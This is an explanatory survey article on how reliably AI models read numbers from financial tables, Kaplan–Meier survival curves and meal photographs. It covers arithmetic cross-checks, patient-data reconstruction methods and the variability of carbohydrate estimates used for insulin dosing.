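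Suppose a company reports $100 million in cash, but the component amounts add up to $95 million. The correct response is 100 and 95. A model that returns 100 and 90 has made a calculation error, while one that returns 105 and 95 has made an extraction error. A response that isn't in the required format is a structural error.

For most of the models, calculation errors made up 70–83% of failures and extraction errors about 10–27%. Fin-o1-14B, a small model trained for finance, had the best overall accuracy, at only 13.9%. Its calculation error rate was 9%, but it broke the required format in 71% of cases.

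These results look like the opposite of FinMMDocR's, but the tests were very different. FinAuditing supplies the figures as tagged text, so there is no image to misread. The models could not use code to calculate, and the prompt forbade explanations, so most of them could not write out intermediate sums. FinAuditing also counts adding up the wrong items as a calculation error. Its method would still work for images, and PlotChain's checkpoints do something similar for engineering plots.

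Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, also removed the image. They converted 24 synthetic spreadsheets, modelled on real private equity reports, to comma-separated text and asked ten model configurations questions about them. The models again had no code. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 82.4% correct. The pooled results of the top three configurations depended heavily on the type of question:

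| Question type | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple look-up | What was a company's value at purchase? | 93.6% |
| Aggregation | What was the average value per fund? | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many unsold investments does each fund have? | 66.7% |
| Complex aggregation | What was the median ratio of debt to earnings for all funds? | 33.3% |

A model can therefore receive every digit correctly and still fail, so better image reading alone wouldn't make these answers reliable. But some failures weren't arithmetic errors. Converting the spreadsheets to text removed colours, borders and merged cells, and the models had to work out which rows belonged to which fund. A third of the answers to counting questions were wrong, even though counting needs very little arithmetic. Ravnik and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet separated errors in understanding the table from errors in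 calculation.

They propose a staged system that first identifies the columns and funds, then extracts one company per request, and does all the calculations in code. A file with 100 companies would take about 100 requests, compared with 1,500 if the system asked for each cell separately. They expect this to eliminate the errors in multi-step calculation, but haven't tested it. Code would still return a wrong average if the model put a company in the wrong fund, and even top models gave the correct number of funds only about 83% of the time.

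### Checks against printed totals

Financial documents often print totals alongside the items that make them up, which gives a program something to check its readings against. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used this to check figures from the 2020–21 budget of the Indian state of Karnataka. The seven volumes have more than 1,000 pages, and many tables continue from one page to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro read an image of each page, along with the data it had extracted from the previous page. A program then ran two kinds of check:

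- In 1,634 cases, it added up the smallest budget items and compared the sum with the printed total. The figures agreed in 80% of cases.
- In 677 cases, it compared a total with the same total in another table. The figures agreed in 96% of cases.

Of the 2,311 checks, 1,952 (84%) passed. The pass rate is different from the share of numbers that the model read correctly, which the researchers couldn't measure because they had no correct dataset to compare with. A single misread item is enough to make a sum fail, and the one failure they show in detail covers four columns, two of which added up. If a typical check covered six rows and four columns, and errors were independent, a model that read 99.1% of numbers correctly would pass about 80% of the checks. The program prints the page and row of each failure, so a person can correct those places without rereading a thousand pages.

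Here is a small invented budget, with several ways a model could misread it:

| Reading | Salaries | Travel | Office costs | Printed total | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,120 | 310 | 275 | 4,705 | Passes |
| One wrong digit | 4,120 | 370 | 275 | 4,705 | Fails by 60 |
| Two errors that cancel | 4,120 | 370 | 215 | 4,705 | Passes |
| Two values swapped | 4,120 | 275 | 310 | 4,705 | Passes |
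| Last year's column | 3,900 | 290 | 260 | 4,450 | Passes |

The check also passes if the model overlooks a heading that gives the amounts in thousands, because the items and the total are then too small by the same factor. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) lists misread currency units among its main sources of error, citing Indonesian documents that use different words and abbreviations for thousands and millions.

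A figure that isn't part of any total can't be checked by addition. If a note under the budget gives unpaid bills of 950 and the model reads 450, the totals still add up. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026), which rechecks totals in company accounts, could not check some lines, mostly for years in which no filing stated how the line should add up.

Taking numbers from the wrong column is a particular risk in wide tables. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) warns that such mistakes survive proofreading because the person checking tends to misread the table in the same way. When the figures in each row are related, the paper's annotators also test that relationship. If a row shows an opening balance, additions, withdrawals and a closing balance, for example, swapping two of those columns will normally break the arithmetic across the row, even though every column still adds up.

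Bank statements offer an even better check because they print a balance after each transaction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a made-up statement in which a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees reduces the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If a model loses the minus sign, the calculated balance is 3,090,250, which is too high by 960,000, twice the payment. The mismatch shows which line is faulty, and its size suggests a lost minus sign. Errors in two transactions can't cancel unnoticed unless the model also misreads the balance between them.

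### How much a passed check proves

Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, studied historical election returns, in which the votes in each column should add up to a printed county total. Random errors pass this check only if they cancel exactly, which rarely happens if the reader is accurate. They show that, under their model of errors, the chance of an error passing the check is at most proportional to the square of the error rate, so making a tenth as many errors would cut the undetected ones by a factor of about a hundred. Filing a column under the wrong candidate is an exception, because it takes only one mistake and leaves the sum unchanged.

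When a reader is inaccurate, passing the check can be weak evidence that a column is correct. On three poorly scanned pages from 1888, TableVision's own reader put 99.2% of the numbers in the correct cells. Its check passed 51 columns, and every number in them was correct. Four open-source OCR programs put at most 19% of the numbers in the correct cells on the same pages. Across all the settings the researchers tried, 23 of these programs' columns passed the check, and all 23 were wrong. Amazon's commercial table reader got 76.7% of the digits right but put only one of 1,494 numbers in the correct cell.

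A check can also fail when the model has read every number correctly. In a larger test on 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, 159 didn't add up. For 118 of those, two readers confirmed every number, so the error was in the printed book. TableVision releases those 118 with a flag and withholds the other 41.

It also never changes a number to make a column add up. In the budget example, suppose the model misreads the office costs as 215 and can't read the travel figure. Subtracting the other items from the total gives 370 for travel, and the check passes with two wrong values. A language model that tries to make its table consistent could fill in the figure this way, much as some models silently rewrite unusual words in scanned text. A developer should run the check in separate code and, when it fails, ask the model for a new reading without telling it what number would fit.

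### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Even if the extracted values are correct, a language model may copy one wrongly when it writes the answer. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposed a way to catch this, developed at the World Bank:

1. A program retrieves the relevant values from a database. Each comes with an identifier, and a record of what it measures, where, when and in what unit.
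2. The model writes its answer and puts each number in a tag with the matching identifier.
3. Ordinary code compares the number with the stored value. Depending on the rule, it may require an exact match or allow rounding, abbreviations such as "K" for thousands, or a small difference if the text includes a word such as "about".
4. The user sees a mark next to each number that passes and a warning next to each one that fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

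The code adds the mark, so a model can't produce one just by writing "verified". If the model leaves out the tags, even correct numbers appear without a mark.

In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The database has 5.69201612823412%, and the model answers 5.69%. The rule requires an exact match, so the answer gets a warning. An answer with all fourteen decimals would have passed, although nobody measures economic growth that precisely. A rule that allows rounding would avoid the warning, but the system has no information about how precise the stored value is.

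The check also doesn't compare the answer with the source document. If GPT-4o's misreading of the Class B certificates goes into a database, an answer of $21,829,000 gets a verification mark, while the correct $21,429,000 gets a warning. Solatorio acknowledges that the protocol guarantees only that a number matches a chosen source, not that the source is true. That may be enough for official statistics, but when a model has read the values from images, the mark could make a reading error more convincing.

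The protocol also doesn't yet cover calculated values. The $829,000 increase would appear without a mark because it isn't in the database. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol to ratios and totals by recalculating them from stored values. The increase would then get a mark too, since 21,829,000 minus 21,000,000 is 829,000.

To check the reading itself, someone has to go back to the image. Lonkar recommends that each extracted value keep a link to its exact place on the page, a copy of the text as printed, and the results of any arithmetic checks. These are recorded separately so that passing an arithmetic check by chance doesn't hide a value's lack of support on the page. The framework is theoretical and includes no test of how many errors reviewers would catch. But a reviewer who saw $21,829,000 beside a crop of the original would have a good chance of noticing that the 8 should be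 a 4.

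## Survival curves turned into patient data and hazard ratios

Clinical trials usually publish survival curves but not the individual patient records. Other researchers often want those records, for instance to pool trials in a meta-analysis or to estimate how many years of life a new drug adds. They therefore use the published curve to construct a list of made-up patients who would produce it. The list has one row per patient, as real trial data does, and statistical software treats it the same way. Vision-language models now help read the curves.

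The picture is a Kaplan–Meier curve. It starts at 100% and drops whenever patients die or have some other event that the trial counts, such as a relapse. The size of each drop depends on the number at risk, which is the number of patients still under observation just before it. A patient who leaves the study, or reaches its end, without an event is called censored. Censored patients count as at risk until they leave. With d events among n patients at risk at each event time, the curve's height is

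S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

multiplied over all event times up to t. Suppose 100 patients start and 10 die in month 2, which takes the curve to 90%. Another 20 then leave the study, so 70 remain at risk. If 7 of them die in month 5, the curve falls by a tenth of its height, to 81%. Many papers print the number at risk below the curve at regular times, in this case perhaps 100 at the start and 63 at month 6.

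The hazard is the rate at which patients still at risk have the event. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the treatment group divided by the hazard in the control group, so a ratio of 0.68 means a 32% lower rate. If the ratio is constant over time, it equals ln S(treatment)/ln S(control) at any time, where S is the survival probability. Researchers normally estimate the ratio with a Cox model, which compares each patient who has an event with everyone still at risk at that moment. The estimate therefore depends on who was at risk at the time of each event, which the curve alone doesn't show.

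### The Guyot algorithm

The usual way to rebuild the records comes from Guyot, Ades and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data*. Titman (2026), in *Using Quadratic Programming to Reconstruct Data*, calls it by far the most commonly used method. It needs points read from the curve, and works best with the printed numbers at risk and the total number of events. One of its examples is a trial of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, in which 213 patients were at risk at the start and 122 after ten months, when the curve stood at 60.8%. The algorithm handles this first interval as follows:

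1. Without censoring, 213 × 0.608, or about 130 patients, would still be at risk at month 10. The paper gives 122, so the first guess is that 8 were censored.
2. It spreads the 8 censoring times evenly over the ten months.
3. At each point read from the curve, it multiplies the number at risk by the relative drop and rounds to a whole number of events. The first point is at 99.4%, and 213 × 0.006 is 1.3, so it records one event.
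4. If the number left at month 10 isn't 122, it changes the number of censored patients and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it is.

The algorithm then moves to the next interval. Papers usually don't report the number at risk at the end of the last interval, so the algorithm assumes censoring continues there at the earlier rate. If the paper gives the total number of events, the algorithm adjusts the result to match it.

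The even spacing in step 2 is an assumption, and other choices can fit the published information equally well. Here are two datasets for the small example above:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in month 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Censored between months 2 and 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Deaths in month 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Censored after the deaths in month 5 | 0 | 18 |
| At risk at month 6 | 63 | 63 |
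| Height of the curve at month 6 | 81% | 81% |

Both datasets give the same curve and numbers at risk, but one has 17 deaths and the other 19. The Guyot algorithm would return a third dataset, with 9 deaths in month 2 and 8 in month 5.

*Pseudo-IPD Reconstruction from Published Kaplan-Meier Curves under Unidentified Within-Interval Censoring* (Tai, Wang and Wells, 2026) examines how much the unknown timing of censoring within an interval matters. In one group of the melanoma trial CheckMate 067, the number at risk fell from 314 to 218 in the first three months. The Guyot algorithm attributes this decrease to 61 events and 35 censored patients. The curve has 21 drops in that time, and by the paper's formula there are about 1.3 quadrillion ways to distribute the 35 censored patients before, between and after those drops.

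Most of these patterns differ very little, so Tai and colleagues compared a few broad ones. Halfway through the interval, about 25 of the 35 patients have left if censoring comes early, 17 or 18 if it is evenly spread, and 9 if it comes late. The redrawn survival curve was close to the published one in every case, so a close match is weak evidence that the reconstructed follow-up times are right.

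In simulated trials of 300 patients, the choice of pattern mattered more when the numbers at risk were further apart. Even when the number of events in each interval was known, the error in restricted mean survival time (the average time that patients survive up to a fixed date) varied between patterns by 0.18 months with numbers at risk every three months, and by 0.53 months with one number a year. Tai and colleagues recommend repeating the final analysis with several patterns.

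### What the confidence interval leaves out

An analysis of reconstructed data produces a hazard ratio with a 95% confidence interval. The interval describes how much the ratio could vary by chance, depending on which patients the trial enrolled. Its width depends mainly on the number of events, because the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly √(1/d₁ + 1/d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of events in the two groups. The formula is the same whether the events come from hospital records or an image, so reading error and the ambiguity about censoring do not widen the interval.

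The head and neck cancer trial shows this well. Its published hazard ratio was 0.68, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.89, and the reconstructed data gave 0.73, from 0.57 to 0.94. On the logarithmic scale on which such intervals are calculated, the reconstructed one is about 7% narrower, although the data behind it are less certain. (Some of the difference between the two ratios may come from how the trial's authors did their original analysis.)

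Guyot and colleagues had three people reconstruct six pairs of curves twice each, with different amounts of printed information. These are the typical errors:

| Information printed with the curve | Error in survival | Error in the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at risk and total events | 0.27 points | 1.7% |
| Numbers at risk only | 0.36 points | 2.8% |
| Total events only | 0.28 points | 3.7% |
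| Only the number at the start | 0.33 points | 22% |

The curve was reproduced well in all four cases, so the large error in the last row comes from the missing information about censoring. Without it, the algorithm assumes that no patients were censored and so counts too many events. The standard errors were about 13% too small on average, which made the confidence intervals too narrow in the case where the hazard ratios were least reliable.

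Omitting reconstruction error usually matters little for a single trial with full information. With 100 events in each group, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 0.14, and a typical reconstruction error of 0.017 is only an eighth of that. But pooling ten such trials reduces the standard error to about 0.045. If the same tool misreads all ten in the same direction, the reconstruction error doesn't shrink and becomes more than a third of the standard error.

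Kim, Chalise and He (2025), in *Reconstructing patient level survival data from published Kaplan-Meier curves*, rebuilt patient data from 46 published curves. The resulting hazard ratios and confidence intervals mostly differed from the reported ones by less than 5%. That is good agreement, but even small errors can change a conclusion. If the upper limit of a published confidence interval is 0.98, a 5% error can raise it to 1.03, and the treatment's benefit is no longer statistically significant.

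### Reading the curves with AI

In these earlier studies, people usually clicked on points along the curve. *KM-GPT* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. OCR and GPT-5 read the axes, group labels and numbers at risk. Conventional image-processing code traces the curves, and an adapted Guyot algorithm produces the patient data.

KM-GPT processed 538 of 540 synthetic single-curve plots and read all their axis ranges and numbers at risk correctly. The median error in survival was 0.5 percentage points. Errors grew in the last quarter of follow-up, partly because few patients remain by then and partly because the code sometimes mistook a curve near the bottom of the plot for the axis. Extrapolations depend heavily on this part of the curve.

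On plots from three real breast cancer trials, the median survival times that KM-GPT reconstructed were within 0.3 months of the published ones, but the confidence intervals didn't always match as well. For one group, the published interval ran from 16.1 months to "not reached", meaning that the data gave no upper limit, while KM-GPT's ran from 16.2 to 31.0 months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to heavy censoring near the median. An analyst who saw only the reconstructed data would wrongly think that the trial had established an upper limit.

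Much cheaper approaches can be about as accurate. *A low-cost LLM method to extract lifespan curves from published articles* (2026) describes a single prompt that costs about $0.002 per plot. Its average error on 32 synthetic plots was 1.6 percentage points over the whole curve. *KMGen* (2026), in which an AI agent writes new code to trace each figure, reported 1.5 points on similar plots, at a measured cost of about $2.90 each. The low-cost method had average errors of 1.6 to 1.9 points on real figures for which the researchers had the individual lifespans.

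The same study used a second tool, SurvdigitizeR, to check the readings, and combined the two tools' readings when they agreed. This reduced the error on synthetic plots only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. On the real figures, SurvdigitizeR seldom produced any output, so there was usually nothing to compare the readings with.

### Claude and the 80-year extrapolation

In *Validation of a General-Purpose AI Agent (Claude) for Kaplan-Meier Curve Digitization*, Zerda, Dhiab and colleagues (2026) had Claude digitise 118 curves from 30 trials, rebuild the patient data with the Guyot algorithm, fit six standard survival models and extend them to 80 years. Health agencies use such extrapolations to decide whether a drug is worth its price. The researchers compared the results with those from manual digitisation.

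For each curve, they recorded the largest gap between the two versions at any time. The median of these gaps was 0.040, or four percentage points. The true patient data were not available, so the gaps include errors in the manual versions and leave out any error that both versions share.

The median average difference between the extrapolated curves is even smaller, at 0.001, but most patients will have died long before year 80, and two curves that are both near zero can't differ much. An average difference of 0.001 over 80 years still corresponds to as much as a month of mean survival. Zerda and colleagues found that the extrapolations diverged more over longer periods, and they warn that long-term results and the choice of model are sensitive to how the curves are read.

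A simple model shows how large the effect of a four-point error can be. It assumes a constant death rate and estimates that rate only from survival at three years:

| True survival at 3 years | Survival read from the curve | Mean survival from the true value | Mean survival from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 3.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 90% | 94% | 28 years | 48 years |

In the second row, the reading error lowers the estimated death rate by 41%, because 6% of patients seem to have died instead of 10%. Real models use the whole curve and often include deaths from old age, so their results would be less extreme. But the example shows why a four-point error can be harmless for one drug and decisive for another.

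Claude's largest errors were on monochrome figures in which only the line style distinguished the groups. Where a dashed and a dotted curve cross, a model can easily follow the wrong one. It can also mislabel a whole curve. *Development of a local neural network assisted workflow for deterministic reconstruction* (2026) reports that its specialised digitiser matched curves to the right groups with 90.5% accuracy. If the two groups of the head and neck cancer trial were swapped, the published hazard ratio of 0.68 would become 1.47, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.92. A beneficial treatment would seem harmful, and the result would still be statistically significant.

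Colour doesn't always prevent this problem, because image compression can blur colours together. *Impact of Image Quality on Automated Kaplan-Meier Curve Digitisation* (Philip, Younan and Gunsoy, 2026) tested 25 degraded versions of a plot with one red and one blue curve. GPT-5 mini read the axes and counted the curves correctly every time, but SurvdigitizeR, which traced the curves, failed to produce two usable ones in 36 of 75 runs.

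Those failures were easy to detect because the tool returned at most 104 points per curve instead of about 955. Blur was more dangerous because it could cause errors that passed the checks. In the worst such case, the estimated difference in mean survival between the groups was wrong by 0.45 months, which would be about a tenth of the treatment's benefit if death rates in this simulated trial were constant.

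### StochIKM's three constraints

Ke, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *StochIKM*, return a set of datasets instead of one. GPT-5 reads the figure, and a random search then looks for patient data that satisfy three constraints:

- **Numbers at risk.** The dataset must reproduce every printed number at risk exactly.
- **The curve.** At every time read from the figure, the dataset's curve must lie within half the width of the drawn line from the digitised one. Each event must also be within one pixel column of the drop that revealed it.
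- **Printed summaries.** The total number of events must match. The median survival must match to within one pixel column plus half of the last printed digit. The confidence interval for the median must overlap the published one by at least 80%, measured as the length they share divided by the length they cover together. The method skips any summary that the paper doesn't give.

Suppose a plot shows 60 months across 600 pixels and survival from 0 to 100% over 400 pixels, with a line 4 pixels thick. One pixel column represents 0.1 months, and half the line's thickness represents 0.5 percentage points. If the paper gives the median as 20.0 months, the dataset's median must be between 19.85 and 20.15. A sharper image with a thinner line would narrow these limits, whereas a fixed 5% tolerance would allow anything from 19 to 21 months.

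The search works through the curve one interval at a time:

1. It estimates the number of censored patients from the curve and the numbers at risk. In one attempt out of ten, it picks this number at random instead, so that it can also reach unusual solutions.
2. It draws a random time for each censored patient.
3. It calculates the events from the drops in the curve, much as the Guyot algorithm does.
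4. It adjusts the number of censored patients until the number at risk is right at the end of the interval.
5. It checks the other constraints. If the interval fails, it tries again, and after 200 failures it starts over from the beginning of the curve.

The program repeats this until it has 50 datasets. If 2,000 runs produce none, it loosens whichever constraint caused the most failures and records the change. For example, it can let the number of events differ by up to 3.5%, since some papers count events that happened after the end of the plotted curve. It can eventually drop the constraints on the median and its interval, but it never loosens the constraint on the numbers at risk. If still no dataset fits, it labels the figure irreconcilable and returns no data.

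The refusal is logically sound because the trial's real patient data produced the curve, the numbers at risk and the summaries. If GPT-5 has read everything correctly, at least one dataset must satisfy all three constraints. If the search finds none, then the reading is wrong, the published figure is wrong, or the search missed a solution. Finding a dataset doesn't prove that the reading was right.

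### The comparison with IPDfromKM

Ke and colleagues applied StochIKM to 108 patient groups in 28 cancer trials. They compared it with IPDfromKM, a widely used refinement of the Guyot algorithm by Liu, Zhou and Lee (2021), in *IPDfromKM*. Both programs received the same curves and numbers at risk from GPT-5. The preprint gives two incompatible accounts of the results, one after the other, which look like text from different drafts. Its abstract uses the figure of 79 groups, but its table of results uses 97:

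| | Account with 97 groups | Account with 79 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups whose curve could be traced | 104 | 101 |
| Traced groups with no acceptable dataset | 0 | 15 |
| All numbers at risk correct, StochIKM | 97 of 97 | 79 of 79 |
| All numbers at risk correct, IPDfromKM | 44 of 97 | 33 of 79 |
| Typical error in median survival, StochIKM | 0.00 months | 0.01 months |
| Typical error in median survival, IPDfromKM | 0.10 months | 0.13 months |
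| Largest error, StochIKM | 0.91 months | 0.91 months |
| Largest error, IPDfromKM | 1.32 months | 5.26 months |

The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison of typical errors, but it leaves unclear whether StochIKM found data for every traced curve or returned none for about one in seven. According to the first account, 42 of the 97 groups needed relaxed constraints, so the program often couldn't find data under its original constraints.

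StochIKM's advantage comes partly from how its datasets are selected. It discards any dataset with the wrong numbers at risk, and normally any whose median is too far from the published one. For the comparison in the table, the researchers then chose the dataset with the closest median from up to 50, while IPDfromKM had only one. The overlap with the published confidence intervals was nearly the same for both programs. The comparison shows that StochIKM's data agree better with the source paper, but not that hazard ratios calculated from them are more accurate.

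In one of the trials, the published median survival times were 49.8 and 42.0 months. StochIKM matched both, and each median varied by about 0.4 months across its 50 datasets. IPDfromKM gave 51.1 and 43.0 months, with no indication that either could be wrong.

### Using all 50 datasets

To carry this uncertainty into a hazard ratio, an analyst can use the standard rules for combining results from multiple imputation, a method for filling in missing data several times:

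1. Pair each of the 50 treatment datasets with one of the 50 control datasets.
2. Fit a Cox model to each pair, and record the logarithm of the hazard ratio and its standard error.
3. Average the 50 logarithms to get the combined estimate.
4. Average the 50 squared standard errors. This is W, the variance due to the sampling of patients.
5. Calculate the variance of the 50 logarithms. This is B, the variance due to the ambiguity of the figure.
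6. Add them as W + (1 + 1/50) B, and take the square root to get the combined standard error.

Suppose the combined hazard ratio is 0.80, the typical standard error is 0.11, and the logarithms of the 50 hazard ratios have a standard deviation of 0.04. A single dataset with the same ratio would give a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.99. Including the variation between datasets raises the standard error slightly, to 0.117, and the interval then runs from 0.64 to 1.01, so the result is no longer statistically significant. Averaging the 50 hazard ratios but keeping the interval from one dataset would still show a significant result.

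The rules assume that the datasets are drawn at random from all possible datasets, weighted by probability. StochIKM's search doesn't guarantee this. It draws censoring times uniformly within each interval, so on average its datasets still have the even spacing that the Guyot algorithm assumes. With 35 censored patients, as in the CheckMate 067 example, about 12 to 23 would have left by the middle of the interval in 95% of random draws. In the early and late patterns that Tai and colleagues tried, 25 and 9 patients had left by then, so the 50 datasets would rarely include similar patterns. An analyst could add a few as a separate check.

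The spread also misses any error that GPT-5 made in reading the figure, because all 50 datasets start from the same reading. Take a trial with 500 patients in each group, of whom 400 are still at risk after three years. Survival is high, so the vertical axis runs only from 80% to 100%, but the model reads the lowest label as 60%. If nearly all the censoring comes at the end of the period, the results are roughly as follows:

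| | Correct axis | Misread axis |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at 3 years, treatment | 96% | 92% |
| Survival at 3 years, control | 94% | 88% |
| Deaths, treatment | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths, control | 30 | 60 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.37 to 1.16 | 0.44 to 0.97 |

The hazard ratio barely changes, but twice as many deaths make the interval narrower, and a non-significant result becomes significant. The numbers at risk still fit because the extra deaths replace censored patients. The curve also fits because the search compares it with the misread version. There is no median to check because most patients are still alive. Only a printed total of 50 deaths would reveal the error, and many papers may not report the total. If the time axis were stretched, the hazard ratio would stay the same because the order of events doesn't change, but the survival times would be wrong.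 A printed median would normally reveal this error.

To include this kind of error, the analyst would have to repeat the reading as well as the reconstruction, preferably with a different model or a person checking the axis labels.

### Subgroups without a curve

Trials sometimes don't publish the survival curve that researchers need. A trial may show a curve for all patients but give only a median and a hazard ratio for those whose tumours have little PD-L1, a protein that helps predict whether immunotherapy will work. *RESOLVE-IPD* (Lang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first rebuilds the data for all patients, then searches for ways to assign each patient to a subgroup that reproduce the published subgroup results.

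When a journal publishes the figure as vector graphics, the program takes the exact coordinates of the lines from the file instead of measuring pixels. It also reads the small marks that show when patients were censored, so it doesn't have to assume that they were evenly spaced. Ke and colleagues left these marks out of StochIKM because current models can't read them reliably from ordinary images.

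The subgroup assignments remain ambiguous even with perfect data. In a simulated trial, 1,000 searches found 809 different assignments that reproduced all the summary results exactly. Lang and colleagues then combined four trials of immunotherapy for oesophageal cancer. One had a usable curve for patients with low PD-L1, and for the other three they kept 425, 489 and 1,063 plausible assignments.

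They ran the meta-analysis 500 times, each time with one randomly chosen assignment per trial. This is the Monte Carlo method with subgroup labels as the uncertain input. Median survival with immunotherapy averaged 8.25 months and ranged from 8.02 to 8.44 across the runs, compared with 7.33 months (7.21 to 7.47) for chemotherapy. The statistical uncertainty within each run was much larger, with a confidence interval about five months wide for immunotherapy. So not knowing which patients belonged to the subgroup had little effect on this result.

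The assignment mattered more for the hazard ratio between months 6 and 12, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, meaning that immunotherapy lowered the death rate in that period by 16% to 34%. The benefit was statistically significant in all 500 runs, which is stronger evidence than a single significant result. In the first six months and after month 18, the intervals often included a hazard ratio of 1, or no effect.

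The 500 runs cover only the assignments the search found, and the search may have found some kinds more easily than others. The runs also all start from a single reconstruction of each trial, so an error in the original reading would be present in every run, as with StochIKM.

### A digitiser that flags doubtful readings

*Vision-Guided Reconstruction of Individual Patient Data from Kaplan-Meier Curves* (Szilcz and Flores, 2026) describes a tool in which a vision-language model proposes where the axes and curves are, other software locates them precisely, and the Guyot algorithm rebuilds the patient data. The tool gives a confidence score for its reading of each axis and marks unreliable points for a person to review. Checking the axes is important because a misread axis affects everything calculated from the curve.

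The evidence is thin. The researchers tested the tool on only six synthetic figures with known values, and every curve was within 1.5 months and 3 percentage points of the truth. They also checked 24 new figures by laying the reconstructed curve over the original, and found no errors in the results that the tool had marked as high-confidence. Even if all 24 had been high-confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. They report no unflagged errors in another 91 figures. Szilcz is the founder and chief executive of Viti Science, and so may have a commercial interest in the tool's success.

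An overlay is also a poor test for the most serious errors. If the model reads an axis label of 80% as 60%, the reconstructed survival values are wrong, but they still match the original curve perfectly when drawn over the figure with the same wrong scale. KM-GPT's built-in check has the same weakness because it compares the reconstructed curve with the extracted one.

Researchers already use such reconstructions to assess treatments. *Pertuzumab in HER2-positive breast cancer*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, rebuilt survival data from five trials with vision-based extraction and IPDfromKM. Its acceptance limits allowed the reconstructed curve to differ from the source by up to five percentage points at any time, which is more than the two-point gap between the treatment and control groups in the example with the misread axis.

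## Meal photographs turned into insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes produce practically no insulin of their own. Before a meal they inject a dose, or have a pump deliver one, that should match the carbohydrate they are about to eat. The basic calculation is a single division:

dose (units) = carbohydrate (grams) / carbohydrate ratio (grams per unit)

With a ratio of 10, a meal containing 60 g of carbohydrate needs 6 units of insulin, and every 10 g of error in the count changes the dose by 1 unit. The same error changes the dose by 2 units at a ratio of 5 and by half a unit at a ratio of 20. The division doesn't change the relative error, so a count that is 20% too high gives a dose that is 20% too high. Calculating a growth rate from two bars can turn a small reading error into a large one, but here an error causes harm only if it is already large, which is often the case.

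A model can read sales directly from a chart, but to get grams of carbohydrate from a meal photograph it has to identify each food, judge how much of it is on the plate and apply a typical carbohydrate content. Sugar in a sauce is invisible, and *Predicting Postprandial Glycemic Response from Meal Images, Clinical Variables, and Gut Microbiome* (2026) warns that portion size cannot be reliably inferred from ordinary colour photographs. Reading error here is therefore the difference between the model's estimate and the food's true carbohydrate content, even though no reader could determine all of that content from the image.

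### One photograph, 500 answers

*I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published in April 2026 on the diabetes technology website Diabettech, reports the results of repeatedly asking four models to count the carbohydrates in 13 phone photographs of meals. The site's author sent each photograph to each model about 500 times, for a total of 26,904 queries. The author adapted the prompt from iAPS, an open-source system that controls an insulin pump, and ran the models at their lowest randomness setting. The full paper is a preprint, which the author was submitting to the journal *Diabetologia*.

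| Model | Median variation | Median insulin range | Largest insulin range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The variation is the standard deviation of a model's answers for one photo, divided by their mean. The insulin range is the difference between the highest and lowest answers for one photo, converted to insulin at 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

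A photo of paella produced the largest range. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 g of carbohydrate, or from 5.5 to 48.4 units of insulin. Hacker News commenter YeGoblynQueenne quoted the preprint's statement that the four restaurant dishes, which included the paella, had no reference value, so the error of each dose is unknown. But the two extremes are 42.9 units apart, so at least one of them was wrong by more than 21 units.

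The ranges also widen with the number of queries. If a model's answers follow a bell curve, 500 answers span about six standard deviations, while two differ by only about 1.1 standard deviations on average. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's median variation, two queries about a 60 g meal would typically differ by 7 g, or 0.7 units of insulin. So the usual disagreement is modest, and the danger comes from particular photos and rare answers. An app could block some of these errors by rejecting carbohydrate estimates above a plausible limit. A limit of 200 g would have stopped the 484 g estimate, but not an estimate of 150 g for a small snack.

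For a meal with 34 g of carbohydrate, one Gemini 2.5 Pro answer would have led to an insulin overdose of 11.3 units, which means that the model estimated about 147 g.

### The cheese sandwich

The cheese sandwich was the food in the study whose carbohydrate content was known most reliably. The packet listed 20 g for each of its two slices of bread, and cheddar has almost none, so the reference was 40 g. Estimates from Claude and both Gemini models clustered around 28 g, which is 12 g too low and would mean 1.2 units too little insulin. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g, which would mean 3.4 units too much, and its answers also varied a lot.

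Claude's error was almost entirely systematic. The standard deviation of its 510 answers was 0.3%, or less than a tenth of a gram. Someone who treated them as independent measurements would report 28 g with a 95% margin of error under 0.01 g, but the true value was 12 g away.

Diabettech advises users to ask three to five times and see whether the answers vary wildly. It also calls the spread of repeated answers the only reliable signal of uncertainty. The sandwich is a counterexample, although the same post warns that consistency alone isn't enough:

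| Way of asking | Estimate | Error in the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude five times | 28 g | 1.2 units too little |
| Claude and both Gemini models, once each | 28 g | 1.2 units too little |
| All four models, median | 28 g | 1.2 units too little |
| All four models, mean | 39.5 g | 0.05 units too little |
| GPT-5.4 many times, mean | 74 g | 3.4 units too much |

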